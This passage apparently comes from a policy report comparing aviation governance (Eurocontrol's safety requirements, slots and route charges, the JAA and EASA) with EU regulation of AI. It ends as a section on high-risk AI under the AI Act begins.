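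Foreign authorities drew a similar lesson about the MAX. The FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020, but EASA reviewed the flight controls itself and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Repeating the FAA's work took time and money, but it let these authorities check the aircraft itself.

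## How Eurocontrol gets states and airlines to comply

Eurocontrol's six founding states wanted it to control air traffic itself, as a single service for the upper airspace, where jets cruise. Jet airliners were new and could cross Belgium in about a quarter of an hour, so one flight might pass through several national control services in quick succession. Belgium, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom signed the founding convention on 13 December 1960, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *"EUROCONTROL" International Convention relating to co-operation for the Safety of Air Navigation*). The convention took effect on 1 March 1963, the day after France ratified it.

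France and Britain soon decided to keep control of their own upper airspace, mainly because their air forces also used it and controlling it was tied to national defence. They probably also had less to gain from common control than their smaller neighbours, since a flight spends far longer over France than over Luxembourg. In February 1981, the member states signed a revised convention that formally dropped the goal of common control and left Eurocontrol mainly to coordinate national services.

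The other four states went ahead with a joint centre at Maastricht, which opened in 1972. It controls the upper airspace of Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-west Germany. Before the pandemic it handled more than 1.9 million flights a year, according to ATC Network's *Aviation leaders meet in Maastricht to mark 50 years of cross-border cooperation*. Pilots there must follow the controllers' instructions, as they would anywhere else, so Eurocontrol does not have to persuade them. But after 50 years, Maastricht was still the only multinational centre in Europe that served both civil and military aircraft.

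In the rest of Europe, Eurocontrol has instead had to rely on writing safety requirements, publishing comparisons of national services, assigning take-off times and collecting airlines' payments.

### Safety requirements and their monitoring

The Eurocontrol Safety Regulatory Requirements (ESARRs) were six sets of rules for air traffic services. Eurocontrol's Safety Regulation Commission drafted them, and its Permanent Commission, which represents the member states, approved them. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, national authorities then had to write them into their own rules. Like ICAO standards, ESARRs therefore reached air traffic controllers through the state.

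SKYbrary's *ESARR Implementation* (2022) gives the deadlines and the number of states that reported full implementation. The counts come from 19 of the 40 states in the monitoring programme.

| Requirement | Subject | Final deadline | States reporting full implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESARR 1 | Safety oversight by national authorities | November 2007 | 0 |
| ESARR 2 | Reporting and assessing incidents | January 2002 | 8 |
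| ESARR 3 | Safety management systems | July 2003 | 11 |
| ESARR 4 | Assessing and reducing risks | April 2004 | 6 |
| ESARR 5 | Training and competence of staff | April 2005 | 2 |
| ESARR 6 | Software | November 2006 | 2 |

The counts are undated but probably come from about 2007, because most states were then waiting for the EU to turn ESARR 1 into law, which it did in November 2007. The zero for ESARR 1 may therefore not reflect a missed deadline, but the other results do. About five years after the last deadline for ESARR 2, fewer than half of the 19 states had implemented all of it.

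Full implementation is a demanding measure, and many states were close to it. Sixteen had implemented more than 80 per cent of ESARR 2, and 14 had done the same for ESARR 5. But the states reported these figures themselves, and the 21 that supplied no information may well have done worse.

National authorities lacked staff and expertise, the same problem that ICAO's auditors found worldwide. In some countries, controllers could also be prosecuted for mistakes, which discouraged the incident reporting that ESARR 2 required. Air traffic service providers struggled with ESARR 4 because it required them to quantify risks. Even so, providers sometimes applied a requirement before their national authority had published the corresponding rule.

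Governments waiting for binding EU law may also have delayed because they had little incentive to write national rules that they might soon have to replace. The EU later converted much of the ESARRs' content into law.

To check progress, Eurocontrol's Permanent Commission approved the ESARR Implementation Monitoring and Support programme (ESIMS) in November 2002 (SKYbrary's *ESARR Implementation Monitoring and Support (ESIMS)* (2024)). Teams of Eurocontrol staff and officials from other countries' authorities audited states using ICAO's eight critical elements, and each audited state had to write a plan to correct its deficiencies. According to SKYbrary's *ESIMS Results* (2024), the programme matured in 2005 and had completed 28 on-site audits by October 2009. EASA inspections replaced it in 2012.

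The auditors found that nearly all states had the necessary aviation laws, but many supervised providers poorly in practice. Average scores for qualified staff, technical guidance and surveillance were lower than in the previous year's results. This may reflect a change in the sample rather than worse oversight, because the later sample was larger (21 audits instead of 15) and included more states audited after the demanding ESARR 1 had begun to apply.

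Eurocontrol had limited means of following up. Eighteen states reported on their corrective work, but they assessed it themselves, and the programme had the resources for follow-up audits in only two or three states a year. The auditors also found that some national authorities had not specified penalties for providers that broke European rules, so these authorities were not fully equipped to enforce the requirements as Eurocontrol was asking.

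A survey for Eurocontrol gives a more favourable picture. ESR Technology's *2007 ECAC ATM Safety Framework Maturity Survey* (2007) scored how well developed safety arrangements were, mainly from telephone interviews:

| Average score | 2002 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic service providers | 55% | 70% | 76% |
| National safety regulators | 52% | 65% | 71% |

The trend is encouraging, and the regulators interviewed valued Eurocontrol's guidance, training and audits. But people tend to rate their own organisation generously. Two providers gave themselves lower scores in 2007 than in 2006 because a Eurocontrol visit had shown them they were less advanced than they had thought. This is good evidence that the audits are useful, and a reason to distrust the scores of organisations that had not been audited.

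The staffing problem persisted after these scores rose. In its 2011 report, the Safety Regulation Commission said that Europe had met its target for accidents related to air traffic management, but that the Commission was still critically concerned about the lack of qualified staff to collect and analyse safety data (International Airport Review's *Europe meets air safety targets* (2012)).

### The Überlingen collision

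On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two planes. Swiss controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace under an agreement between the two countries' air traffic control services.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), found that one controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed the visual warning of conflicts, and the main telephone lines were out of service. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by phone.

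Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance devices on the two aircraft issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their device, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended into each other's path.

The management in Zurich had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone at night. After two near misses with a single controller on duty, both the Swiss aviation authority and the Swiss accident investigators expressed concern. The Zurich centre replied that the practice was common elsewhere in Europe, and the authority did not stop it. Nobody had carried out an objective risk assessment, and the parties were still discussing the matter when the aircraft collided.

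Eurocontrol's deadlines for safety management systems and controller training did not fall until 2003, after the collision, so Switzerland's failure to meet Eurocontrol's requirements does not fully explain it. *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004), a study under a Eurocontrol contract, concludes that the Swiss authorities already had well-documented procedures in line with ICAO and Eurocontrol guidelines. They lacked the people and experience to carry them out. Two countries could therefore have adopted the same guidelines and still protected an aircraft crossing the border between them very differently.

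The Swiss government fixed much of this itself. After Überlingen and three other fatal accidents since 1998, it had asked the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR to examine its aviation safety. NLR's 2003 report found that Switzerland's safety work was ineffective because of how it was organised, and made 28 recommendations. The government then announced plans to hire 60 more aviation specialists, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss beef up air safety*.

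NLR audited Switzerland again three years later. *Post implementation audit of aviation safety management in Switzerland* (Dees, van der Geest and colleagues, 2006) found that the authority had been reorganised and that its oversight of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic service provider, was sufficiently strong, though still thinly staffed. It cites Skyguide's failure to merge its upper-airspace centres in Zurich and Geneva as possible evidence of better supervision. Eurocontrol's requirements helped in this reform, since the Swiss authority was using ESARR 5 to judge the qualifications of Skyguide's technicians. But the Swiss government supplied the money and authority, and only after a series of disasters.

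Other European countries had the same weakness at their borders as Switzerland. In 2009, seven years after the Überlingen collision, Eurocontrol's auditors still found that authorities across Europe had often not formally settled who supervised air traffic services that crossed a border.

Refusing access to airspace was an effective way to get collision-avoidance devices installed, but it did not ensure that crews knew what to do when the device contradicted a controller. Eurocontrol's member states agreed in 1995 to make the devices compulsory in stages. After 30 September 2001, airliners with more than 30 seats could not use European airspace without one. Both aircraft in the Überlingen collision had the device, including the Tupolev, although Russia was not a member of Eurocontrol. The BFU found that the international and national rules for such conflicts between device and controller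 were incomplete and partly contradictory. Eurocontrol's own publications on the subject contained only descriptions and recommendations.

### Comparing national services in public

Eurocontrol also publishes comparisons of how well national air traffic services perform. Its Performance Review Commission, a group of independent experts, tracks safety, delays, costs and how directly aircraft fly to their destinations. The commission grew out of a 1997 strategy that called for a "strong, transparent and independent" system of review and targets, according to its *Performance Review Report 2024* (2025).

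The long-term record on delays gives little sign that publishing comparisons worked well. In 2024, delays caused by restrictions along the route averaged 2.1 minutes per flight, about as bad as in 2001 (Travel Weekly's *Airlines suffered rising en-route delays in Europe last year, official data confirms*). Europe had many more flights in 2024, more extreme weather and less usable airspace, so services may have improved even though the average delay did not. But Eurocontrol also blamed capacity and staffing problems, which public comparison ought to discourage.

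Costs also still vary widely. According to Eurocontrol's *Report on the Operation of the Route Charges System in 2025*, airlines paid a basic rate of €167.77 in Switzerland and €33.71 in Ireland for the same amount of flying. Differences in wages and traffic complexity explain some of the gap, so even an efficient Swiss service would probably cost more than an Irish one. But an airline can avoid an expensive service only by flying around the country, which burns more fuel, so a provider with poor figures loses few customers.

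Publication can also embarrass the wrong organisation. Euronews (2026) named Lisbon as the least punctual airport in Europe, with only 49 per cent of flights in 2025 leaving on time. Passengers tend to blame the airport. Eurocontrol's study put part of the blame on bad weather and restrictions elsewhere along the route, which the airport cannot control.

Binding targets seem to have had more effect on costs than comparisons did. In *New EU report highlights need for greater investment* (2025), CANSO, the trade association for air traffic service providers, complains that EU efficiency targets obliged providers to cut costs, leaving them less to invest in handling more flights. CANSO wants easier targets, so it has a reason to exaggerate the harm, but its complaint implies that providers changed their spending because of the targets. The performance reports may have helped by giving the EU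 data and methods for setting the targets, rather than by shaming providers.

### How a flight gets its take-off time

Eurocontrol has much more direct influence over when aircraft take off. Before a flight, the airline sends a flight plan to Eurocontrol's central system, which checks the route and forwards the plan to the control centres along it. The system then estimates when each flight will enter each sector, a block of airspace that one small team of controllers handles.

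Each control centre or airport declares how many aircraft it can handle. If flight plans would exceed that number, Eurocontrol spaces out arrivals by holding some flights on the ground (Eurocontrol's *Monthly Briefing July 2025* (2025)). It generally schedules flights in the order they would have arrived, then works backwards from each new arrival time to a calculated take-off time, known as a slot.

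For example, a sector that can accept 30 aircraft an hour has one place every two minutes. A flight would normally take off at 9:20 and enter the sector at 10:10, but the first free place is at 10:25. The flight needs 50 minutes to get there, so its calculated take-off time is 9:35. According to ATC Network, it may leave up to 5 minutes before or 10 minutes after that time, so its window runs from 9:30 to 9:45.

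A flight that misses its departure window normally needs a new slot, which may be much later. Under a 2010 EU regulation, the control tower at the departure airport must ensure that flights keep to their slots, and a pilot may not take off without the tower's clearance. Eurocontrol calculates the time, but a local controller decides whether the aircraft moves. The national authority could take away the licence of a pilot who left without clearance.

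Airlines have good reason to accept this system, because without it more aircraft would burn fuel circling in crowded airspace. But each airline would do better still if its own flights left early and everyone else's waited. A tower that lets flights leave outside their departure windows helps a local airline and may overload controllers several countries away. The shared benefit therefore explains why airlines want the system better than it explains why they comply on each flight.

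In 2025 these measures delayed flights by an average of 2.4 minutes, 17 per cent less than in 2024 (Eurocontrol, *European Aviation Overview*, 2026). The delays are seasonal. They came to 5.3 million minutes in July 2025, roughly a fifth of the year's total, and to 690,000 minutes in February 2026 (Eurocontrol, *Network Operations Report February 2026*, 2026).

Delay totals measure how much waiting the system imposed, and airlines measure punctuality against the timetable. Neither figure shows how many flights kept to their slots. In February 2026, 74.7 per cent of departures were on time, but a flight that leaves 40 minutes late may be exactly on its slot. The 2010 regulation requires an airport to explain the missed slots and say what it is doing about them only if 80 per cent or fewer of its flights with slots kept to them over a year.

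Eurocontrol has less influence over the states whose shortages cause the delays than over airlines. It relies on each national air traffic service to declare its own capacity. If a service has too few controllers and declares that it can take 25 aircraft an hour instead of 30, Eurocontrol delays flights to stay within that limit. It can advise the service and publish the delays, but it cannot order a government to train more controllers.

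### What the EU added by naming a Network Manager

Eurocontrol was already managing traffic flows centrally in the 1990s. In 2011 the European Commission designated it the EU's Network Manager, and later renewed the appointment until the end of 2029. The designation gave Eurocontrol's work a firmer basis in EU law and extended it to coordinating the design of air routes, the use of scarce radio frequencies and the response to crises such as volcanic ash.

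EU law also requires states, providers, airports and airlines to cooperate with the Network Manager. Before this requirement, a state that ignored Eurocontrol's flow measures risked complaints from its neighbours and perhaps arbitration. An EU member state that now ignores them may be breaking EU law, and the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice. The Network Manager still cannot fine anyone. Eurocontrol members outside the EU, such as Türkiye, take part through their membership and agreements with the EU.

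Eurocontrol's designation as Network Manager also helped to settle who supervised it. In 2009, Eurocontrol's auditors reported that the national authorities they audited had no proper arrangements for overseeing the flow management that Eurocontrol ran from Brussels. The service belonged to no single country, so no national authority had a clear duty to inspect it. EASA now supervises the Network Manager.

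### Collecting the charges

Airlines pay for air traffic control through route charges, which Eurocontrol collects for its member states. It sends each airline a monthly bill for all the countries its flights crossed, and pays the proceeds to the states every week. In 2025 it billed €11.8 billion to 6,648 airlines and other aircraft operators.

The charge for each country's zone is:

charge = distance factor × weight factor × unit rate

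The distance factor is the straight-line distance in kilometres between the points where the aircraft enters and leaves the zone, divided by 100. The weight factor is the square root of one-fiftieth of the aircraft's maximum take-off weight in tonnes. Each state calculates its unit rate by dividing the costs it may recover by the traffic it expects.

Take an airliner with a maximum take-off weight of 72 tonnes on its way from Oslo to Barcelona. Its weight factor is √(72 ÷ 50) = 1.2. With invented distances and the 2026 rates that Eurocontrol (2025) approved, the charges for three of the zones it crosses are:

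| Zone | Distance (km) | Distance factor | Weight factor | Unit rate (€) | Charge (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 300 | 3 | 1.2 | 97.89 | 352.40 |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 100 | 1 | 1.2 | 116.65 | 139.98 |
| France | 800 | 8 | 1.2 | 79.58 | 763.97 |
| Total | 1,200 | | | | 1,256.35 |

Because of the square root, an aircraft four times as heavy would pay only twice as much.

Eurocontrol recovered 99.7 per cent of the amount billed to airlines for 2025, leaving about €35 million unpaid. Its ten-year average is the same, despite the pandemic. Airlines successfully disputed the charges for only 8,654 flights in 2025, or 0.08 per cent of the total. Few successful disputes and a simple charging formula make it harder for an airline to justify withholding payment.

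An airline has 30 days to pay, after which Eurocontrol charges interest and can begin enforced recovery (Eurocontrol's *Central route charges billing calendar*). At the 2025 interest rate of 13.79 per cent a year, paying a €10,000 bill 90 days late would cost about €340 extra. Britain's own aviation rules, published by the CAA, the British aviation authority, include both the charge and the interest.

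States and their air traffic service providers can also detain an airline's aircraft or deny it air traffic services at Eurocontrol's request, according to Eurocontrol's *Think Paper 14*. The paper presents these measures as helping to keep the recovery rate high. An airline that owes €50,000 has little reason to risk the detention of an airliner worth tens of millions. The threat also reaches companies from outside Europe, which matters because aircraft registered outside the participating states account for about a quarter of the charges.

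It is hard to tell how much of the 99.7 per cent depends on these threats. Most large airlines would probably pay anyway, as they do for fuel, because they need to keep flying. The threats probably matter most for airlines that are running out of money and choosing which creditors to pay first. Eurocontrol cannot carry out the threats alone, since only a state can authorise detaining an aircraft.

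Member states also take part because Eurocontrol collects charges from airlines and sends them the money. Running the system cost €22 million in 2025, or 0.19 per cent of the amount billed, and a country would struggle to pursue thousands of foreign airlines so cheaply by itself. Egypt, Morocco and Uzbekistan are not members but have also arranged for Eurocontrol to collect their charges, and it billed €411 million for them in 2025. Nobody forced them to use the service, which is clear evidence that governments value it for its own sake.

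Pooling the money has created a new risk, because a body that handles payments for many governments can become a convenient place for others to enforce claims against them. In July 2026, ATCEUC and IFATCA, two organisations representing air traffic controllers, protested in their *Open letter to DG EUROCONTROL* (2026) about court orders that seized or froze route charges meant for the Romanian and Polish air traffic service providers so that creditors could be paid. They took no position on the underlying judgments against states, but worried about the money for air traffic services. Eurocontrol had billed about €337 million for Romania and €367 million for Poland in 2025.

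### Compliance with standards and compliance through services

States were slow to comply with Eurocontrol's safety requirements, while airlines almost always pay its route charges. But paying a bill is much easier than building a competent safety authority. Airlines can also include the charges in their ticket prices, whereas governments agreed to the safety requirements knowing that they lacked staff.

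The requirements gave governments a common target and auditors a standard to check against, and interviews suggest that safety arrangements improved between 2002 and 2007. How far a state complied depended largely on its own staff, money and political will, and in the EU increasingly on binding law.

Airlines comply with take-off times and charges mainly because they cannot operate in Europe without air traffic control. National bodies also enforce compliance, since control towers can refuse clearance and states can detain aircraft or deny them service. Eurocontrol calculates the slot or the bill for the whole of Europe, so national bodies know when to act and airlines have less reason to think that a neighbouring country is treating them differently.

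This influence works mainly on the users of air traffic control and does little to make governments provide enough of it. An airline that does not pay its charges may lose the use of its aircraft, but a state that employs too few controllers still receives its share of the charges every week.

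## Why Europe replaced voluntary aviation codes with binding law

European governments have tried more than once to make flying safer through common rules that nobody could force them to adopt. Eurocontrol wrote such rules for air traffic services. From 1970, national aviation authorities worked through the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) to write similar rules for aircraft, and later for maintenance, pilots and airlines. In 2002 the EU created EASA to take over this work, under laws that apply directly in every member state.

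### A common code with 80 exceptions

Manufacturers pushed hard for the JAA. Companies from several countries were about to build Concorde and the first Airbus together, and a common design code would save them money. According to GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the authorities took the American code for airliners as their model but could not agree on a single text. Each authority therefore kept the right to add its own requirements, known as national variants. The first complete edition of the code, in 1976, had more than 80.

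Airbus launched the A320 in 1984 and decided to have four national authorities certify it jointly. This soon showed how much trouble the variants caused, and by 1988 the authorities and manufacturers had removed them all. In 1987 the JAA's 11 members agreed to examine each new design with one joint team. Each country still issued its own certificate, because the JAA had no legal authority to issue one for all its members.

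Voluntary cooperation produced a single design code, but this took 18 years and required a manufacturer with an aircraft to sell. National variants soon reappeared in the rules for operations and maintenance, perhaps because no single project depended on countries agreeing on those rules.

The JAA rested on an arrangement between authorities that was not legally binding. It had legal personality only through a foundation under Dutch law (Ratajczyk, 2014, *Regional aviation safety organisations*). A minister told the British Parliament that members had to use their "best efforts" to implement a code by its due date (Hansard, 1999).

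The European Community, the EU's predecessor, gave the JAA some legal backing in 1991. GAO reports that from January 1992 the Community's member states had to join the JAA and adopt its existing codes. Later codes had no legal force until either the Community or each country put them into law. Because some codes were mandatory for Community members, the JAA is an imperfect test of voluntary rules.

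### One code in many versions

In 2003 the JAA tried naming and shaming. It published a list showing which members had adopted its seven main groups of codes, and only the United Kingdom had adopted all seven, according to Learmount, a journalist at the magazine Flight International. Greece, Portugal and Turkey had adopted part of the maintenance codes and nothing else.

The table adds information from two lists that EASA has kept. *JAR 66 Licenses* gives the date from which the JAA supported recognition of each country's licences for maintenance staff. The *Mutual recognition recommendation and amendment status table* (2009) shows which version of the code for aeroplane pilots each country was using.

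| Country | Groups of codes adopted by 2003 (out of 7) | Maintenance licences recognised from | Amendment of the pilot code in use, April 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 | February 1999 | 5 |
| France | 6 | September 2000 | 7 |
| Germany | 6 | January 2001 | 2 |
| Italy | 5 | May 2000 (Alitalia only), July 2003 (general) | 3 |
| Greece | Part of 1 | December 2002 | 7 |

Ten of the 30 countries on the 2009 list had reached amendment 7 of the pilot code. They included Greece, one of the slowest in 2003. Germany was five amendments behind. The JAA still recommended that all 30 recognise one another's licences. The amendment numbers do not show how much the versions differed in substance, but an airline hiring pilots from several countries could not assume they had all qualified under the same text.

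Differences in how countries applied the common European code could limit where a pilot could serve as captain. The code let one of an airliner's two pilots be over 60, up to the age of 65. In 1999 France was still departing from the code in its airspace by applying ICAO's standard at the time, which required the captain to be under 60. A British captain of 62 who met the European code therefore could not command a flight over France.

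The JAA's codes were called Joint Aviation Requirements (JARs). Its secretary general, Klaus Koplin, said that "99% are using JARs even if they cannot be enforced". Koplin had an obvious interest in saying so, but authorities plausibly did apply the codes before their parliaments adopted them. Air traffic service providers did the same with some of Eurocontrol's requirements. The codes' lack of legal force matters most when an airline refuses to comply, because an inspector cannot punish it. Koplin conceded that this was bad for safety.

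The EU was partly to blame for the delays. It suggested that its members wait to adopt the JAA's code for airline operations until the code became EU law, according to the trade news site FlightGlobal. It could not become law until it was available in all the EU's working languages. Some countries had already adopted most of the code, so waiting would have widened the gap between them and the rest.

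### What the differences cost manufacturers

The best-documented costs come from disagreements between the JAA and the FAA. GAO found that the two had identically worded rules on segregating electrical wiring but interpreted them differently. The disagreement surfaced so late that Boeing built two versions of the 747-400, one for each interpretation. Boeing also spent about $500,000 on an 11-hour test flight for European officials, although the FAA had already done similar tests and certified the aircraft. Douglas put the cost of European certification for its MD-11 at $21 million.

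The cost of differences *within* Europe is harder to pin down. One example in the same report comes from a leasing company, which calculated in 1989 that an American-certified Boeing 737 had to meet 18 extra design requirements before a British airline could fly it. The changes cost nearly $1 million per aircraft. An American trade official told FlightGlobal that for some manufacturers JAA approval was "the painful lesser of two evils" compared with certification country by country. Other manufacturers still chose to certify in each country separately.

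These figures come from companies that wanted simpler rules, so they may be too high. They also show that common wording is not enough, because two authorities can read the same sentence differently and each be entitled to insist on its own reading.

### Why the EU created EASA

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)595* (2000) sets out the case for a new agency. The Commission complained that every general rule had to go through two procedures, first in the JAA and then in the Community. This caused long delays, and some interested parties used the second procedure to reopen questions settled in the first. The Commission called the JAA's proposals "certainly satisfactory in terms of safety", but said they often conflicted with Community law and had to be rewritten.

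Trade was another reason. The Community had been opening its air transport market since 1988, but countries could still use their own technical rules to keep out products and people approved elsewhere. The Commission also pointed out that American manufacturers dealt with one authority, which certified their aircraft free of charge.

Governments first tried to create EASA by treaty, as an international organisation that would include JAA members outside the EU, and in 1998 they authorised the Commission to negotiate the treaty. But some countries would have had to change their constitutions before a body outside the EU could make rules that applied directly to their citizens, and parliaments might not ratify the treaty. Ratajczyk writes that Britain kept supporting the treaty because it feared transferring more power to Brussels, while Germany thought an EU body would avoid the legal problems.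 In June 2000, ministers agreed that an EU agency was the most practicable option. The EU already had a parliament to make the laws and a court to review the agency's decisions.

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1592/2002* (2002), EASA's founding law, gives the legislators' reasons in its preamble. They wanted citizens to have a "high and uniform level of protection" and countries to accept certified products "without further requirements or evaluation". They also wanted a single expert body to take over some of the national authorities' work, because they judged that member states could not achieve uniform rules well enough by themselves.

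The preamble also says that the transfer should take place without reducing "the current high levels of safety". The legislators complained mainly that the system was slow, uneven and bad for trade, and did not claim that the voluntary codes had made flying dangerous. This is only weak evidence that the JAA's system was safe, since national governments had to approve the text and were unlikely to call their own authorities unsafe.

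### Certifying aircraft types

EASA began work in September 2003. It entirely replaced the national authorities in certifying aircraft designs. A manufacturer with a new airliner applies to EASA, which tells it which specifications the design must meet. The manufacturer then has to show that the design meets them. If EASA is satisfied that it does, and that no other feature makes the aircraft unsafe, it issues a type certificate valid throughout the EU. Each aircraft built to the design still needs its own certificate of airworthiness from a national authority.

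EASA writes detailed specifications, but it cannot make laws. Under the *Meroni* doctrine of the EU's Court of Justice, named after a 1950s case, EU institutions may give an agency only clearly defined executive powers. EASA therefore drafts binding rules for others to adopt, and its own specifications are formally optional. But Ratajczyk notes that once EASA has notified a manufacturer of the specifications for a particular aircraft, they bind the manufacturer in that case. EASA also publishes accepted ways of complying. A manufacturer that follows them is presumed to meet the law, while one that uses another method has to prove that it works.

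After certifying a design, EASA can still suspend or withdraw the certificate, or issue an airworthiness directive, an order that applies to every aircraft of a type. In May 2011 it issued a directive grounding all Dassault Falcon 7X business jets while it investigated an incident. The power to ground aircraft is an enforcement power, so in this role EASA is not a precedent for an AI body without enforcement power.

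EASA took time to recruit the staff it needed. In 2006 it had recruited nearly 300 people from 19 countries but still paid national authorities to do work it could not do itself, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2006). It hoped to do more than 90 per cent of its work in-house by 2008. It paid the authorities €99 an hour, but some charged more than twice that, so industry groups feared EASA would run short of money.

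### Inspecting national authorities

National authorities still license pilots and supervise airlines, and EASA inspects how well they do it. Its current method comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 628/2013* (2013) and resembles ICAO's audits, which cover the same critical elements. EASA decides where to send inspectors based partly on accidents, spot checks of aircraft and earlier audits. Its teams can include officials from other countries' authorities and may visit companies to check whether the inspected authority's paperwork matches what happens there.

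Suppose the inspectors find that an authority has been renewing repair workshops' approvals without visiting the workshops. They compare this evidence with the legal requirement and record a finding, which EASA ranks by its effect on safety. The most serious category is an immediate safety concern, where people are likely to be harmed unless someone corrects the problem at once. The authority has to correct both the fault and its cause, which here would mean inspecting the workshops it had missed and perhaps hiring enough inspectors to keep up.

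If it does not, the matter can go further:

| Situation | Who acts | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| The authority has not dealt satisfactorily with an immediate safety concern | EASA | It informs the other national authorities without delay |
| The workshops' certificates do not comply with EU law, and the authority has not corrected them in time | EASA recommends, and the Commission decides | Other countries may stop recognising the certificates |
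| The state is still breaking EU law | The Commission | It can take the state to the Court of Justice, in what is called an infringement case |
| The state ignores the Court's judgment | The Commission goes back to the Court | The Court can fine the state |

EASA cannot punish a state, and in this role it is much closer to the proposed AI body. In 2006 Mike Ambrose, the head of a European airline association, told the Flight Safety Foundation that reporting states to the Commission was "time consuming and cumbersome" and that EASA needed to "have some teeth". Airlines worried that an authority that ignored the rules would give its own airlines an unfair advantage.

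The threat of losing mutual recognition may work faster than a court case. If other countries stopped recognising the workshops' certificates, the workshops would lose foreign customers and have good reason to complain to their own government. The penalty is blunt, because it could also hurt workshops that had done nothing wrong.

### Who can fine a company

An airline or workshop that holds a national certificate answers to its national authority, which can fine it under national law. Companies that hold EASA's own certificates answer to EASA, but EASA cannot fine them. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 216/2008* (2008), which replaced EASA's founding law, gave the power to fine these companies to the Commission. The Commission can use it only if EASA requests the fine and the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 4 per cent of the company's annual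 turnover, and the Commission can also impose a daily penalty until the company complies. The law that has governed EASA since 2018 keeps this division.

EASA, a technical body, investigates companies, and the Commission, a political one, decides on fines. This protects companies from an agency that might otherwise act as both prosecutor and judge, but it also adds a step. EASA can suspend a certificate without going through the Commission, and a manufacturer that wants to deliver aircraft probably worries more about suspension than about a fine.

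### From Eurocontrol's requirements to EU law

Air traffic control went through a similar change. In 2004 the EU adopted four regulations to create the Single European Sky, a programme for organising airspace and air traffic services across national borders. One of them required the Commission to identify the Eurocontrol safety requirements that should become mandatory in EU law.

The Commission then turned them into EU regulations in stages. After the 2007 regulation on oversight, it had by 2011 issued newer ones on oversight, providers and controllers' licences, and EASA's inspections came to cover these subjects too. As with Eurocontrol's traffic-flow measures, the main change was that the Commission could now take an EU member state to court for ignoring the rules.

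Governments have been slower to give up control over how air traffic services perform. The Commission proposed a reform in 2013, but the member states and the European Parliament never concluded it. In 2020 it proposed making EASA the body that reviews performance, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803* (European Union, 2024), which came 11 years after the first proposal, instead gave the job to a separate board that only advises the Commission. The Commission announced the board's members in October 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission appoints new Performance Review Board*, 2025).

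The new law gives the Commission some influence over the shortages that Eurocontrol can only publicise. The Commission sets EU-wide targets for capacity, cost and the environment. According to EUR-Lex's *Single European Sky (SES)*, each state then proposes binding national targets, which the Commission has to approve. The rules provide for financial incentives, so a service that misses its targets may lose money. The rules apply only from the period starting in 2030, so it is too early to say whether they will lead to more controllers.

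The law leaves many powers with the states, including sovereignty over their airspace, and does not cover military operations. States choose who provides air traffic control and set the penalties for breaking the regulation, though these penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". They may also now decide whether to keep working together in the cross-border blocks of airspace that earlier law provided for. According to the European Parliament's *Implementation of the Single European Sky* (2024), the economic regulator must decide independently of the air traffic service it regulates, but the two may belong to the same organisation. Some of the law's provisions began to apply only on 2 December 2026.

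### Whether the voluntary codes failed

The JAA's record can support the view that voluntary bodies fail and that binding law has to replace them. After more than thirty years, only one member had put all its main codes into law. Public shaming of the others came too late to have helped much. The problems the JAA could not solve also required authority over its members, such as issuing a single certificate or settling whose interpretation was right.

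But EASA built on much of the JAA's work. The Commission planned to keep the JAA's airworthiness codes as accepted ways of meeting the new law. Joint teams had been certifying airliners since the late 1980s, so authorities were used to relying on one another's engineers. GAO found that the JAA also made rules much faster than the FAA, because it involved manufacturers from the start. When the JAA began to wind down in 2006, EASA agreed to keep several JAA working groups going, since work on airline operations and pilot licensing would otherwise have stopped.

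EASA also inherited trust from the JAA, because national authorities that had spent years writing codes together had less reason to fear an agency that would apply those codes. Learmount reported that Claude Probst, who headed the Commission's air safety unit, thought Europe was unlikely to get a supranational authority without a transitional system that won the confidence of the JAA's members. Peters and Pierre (2009), who studied the handover from the JAA to EASA, argue that whether a new institution becomes established depends as much on others tolerating and complying with it as on its own organisation.

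The JAA's contribution can be overstated. Its design code began as an adaptation of the American one, which the EU could have adapted itself. The JAA also had help that other voluntary bodies may lack, since manufacturers wanted common rules and Community law backed some of its codes from 1992. Nobody can know whether governments would have accepted EASA in 2002 without the JAA, though the failure of the treaty suggests that they were wary even with it.

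Binding law did not immediately produce uniform practice either. By February 2007, 19 of the 27 countries listed in EASA (2007) had used at least one opt-out from the first rules on certifying aircraft and the companies that design and build them. The opt-outs covered only how long companies' approvals lasted and when certain provisions took effect. Unlike the JAA's members, these countries could not leave the rest of the rules out of their law.

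The JAA looks more like a necessary first stage than a mistake, but it had reached its limit. Although it could get experts to agree on what made an aircraft safe, it could not make a reluctant government apply the standards they agreed on. The AI Act reverses this order, because the EU made the law binding before supervisors and companies had decades of shared practice in applying it.

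## How high-risk AI is assessed under European law

Under the AI Act, providers assess most high-risk AI systems themselves. The Act requires an outside assessor mainly for products that already need one, such as many medical devices, and for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office can fine companies and order systems off the market.

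The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. For uses such as hiring, the new date is December 2027.

### A system that ranks job applicants

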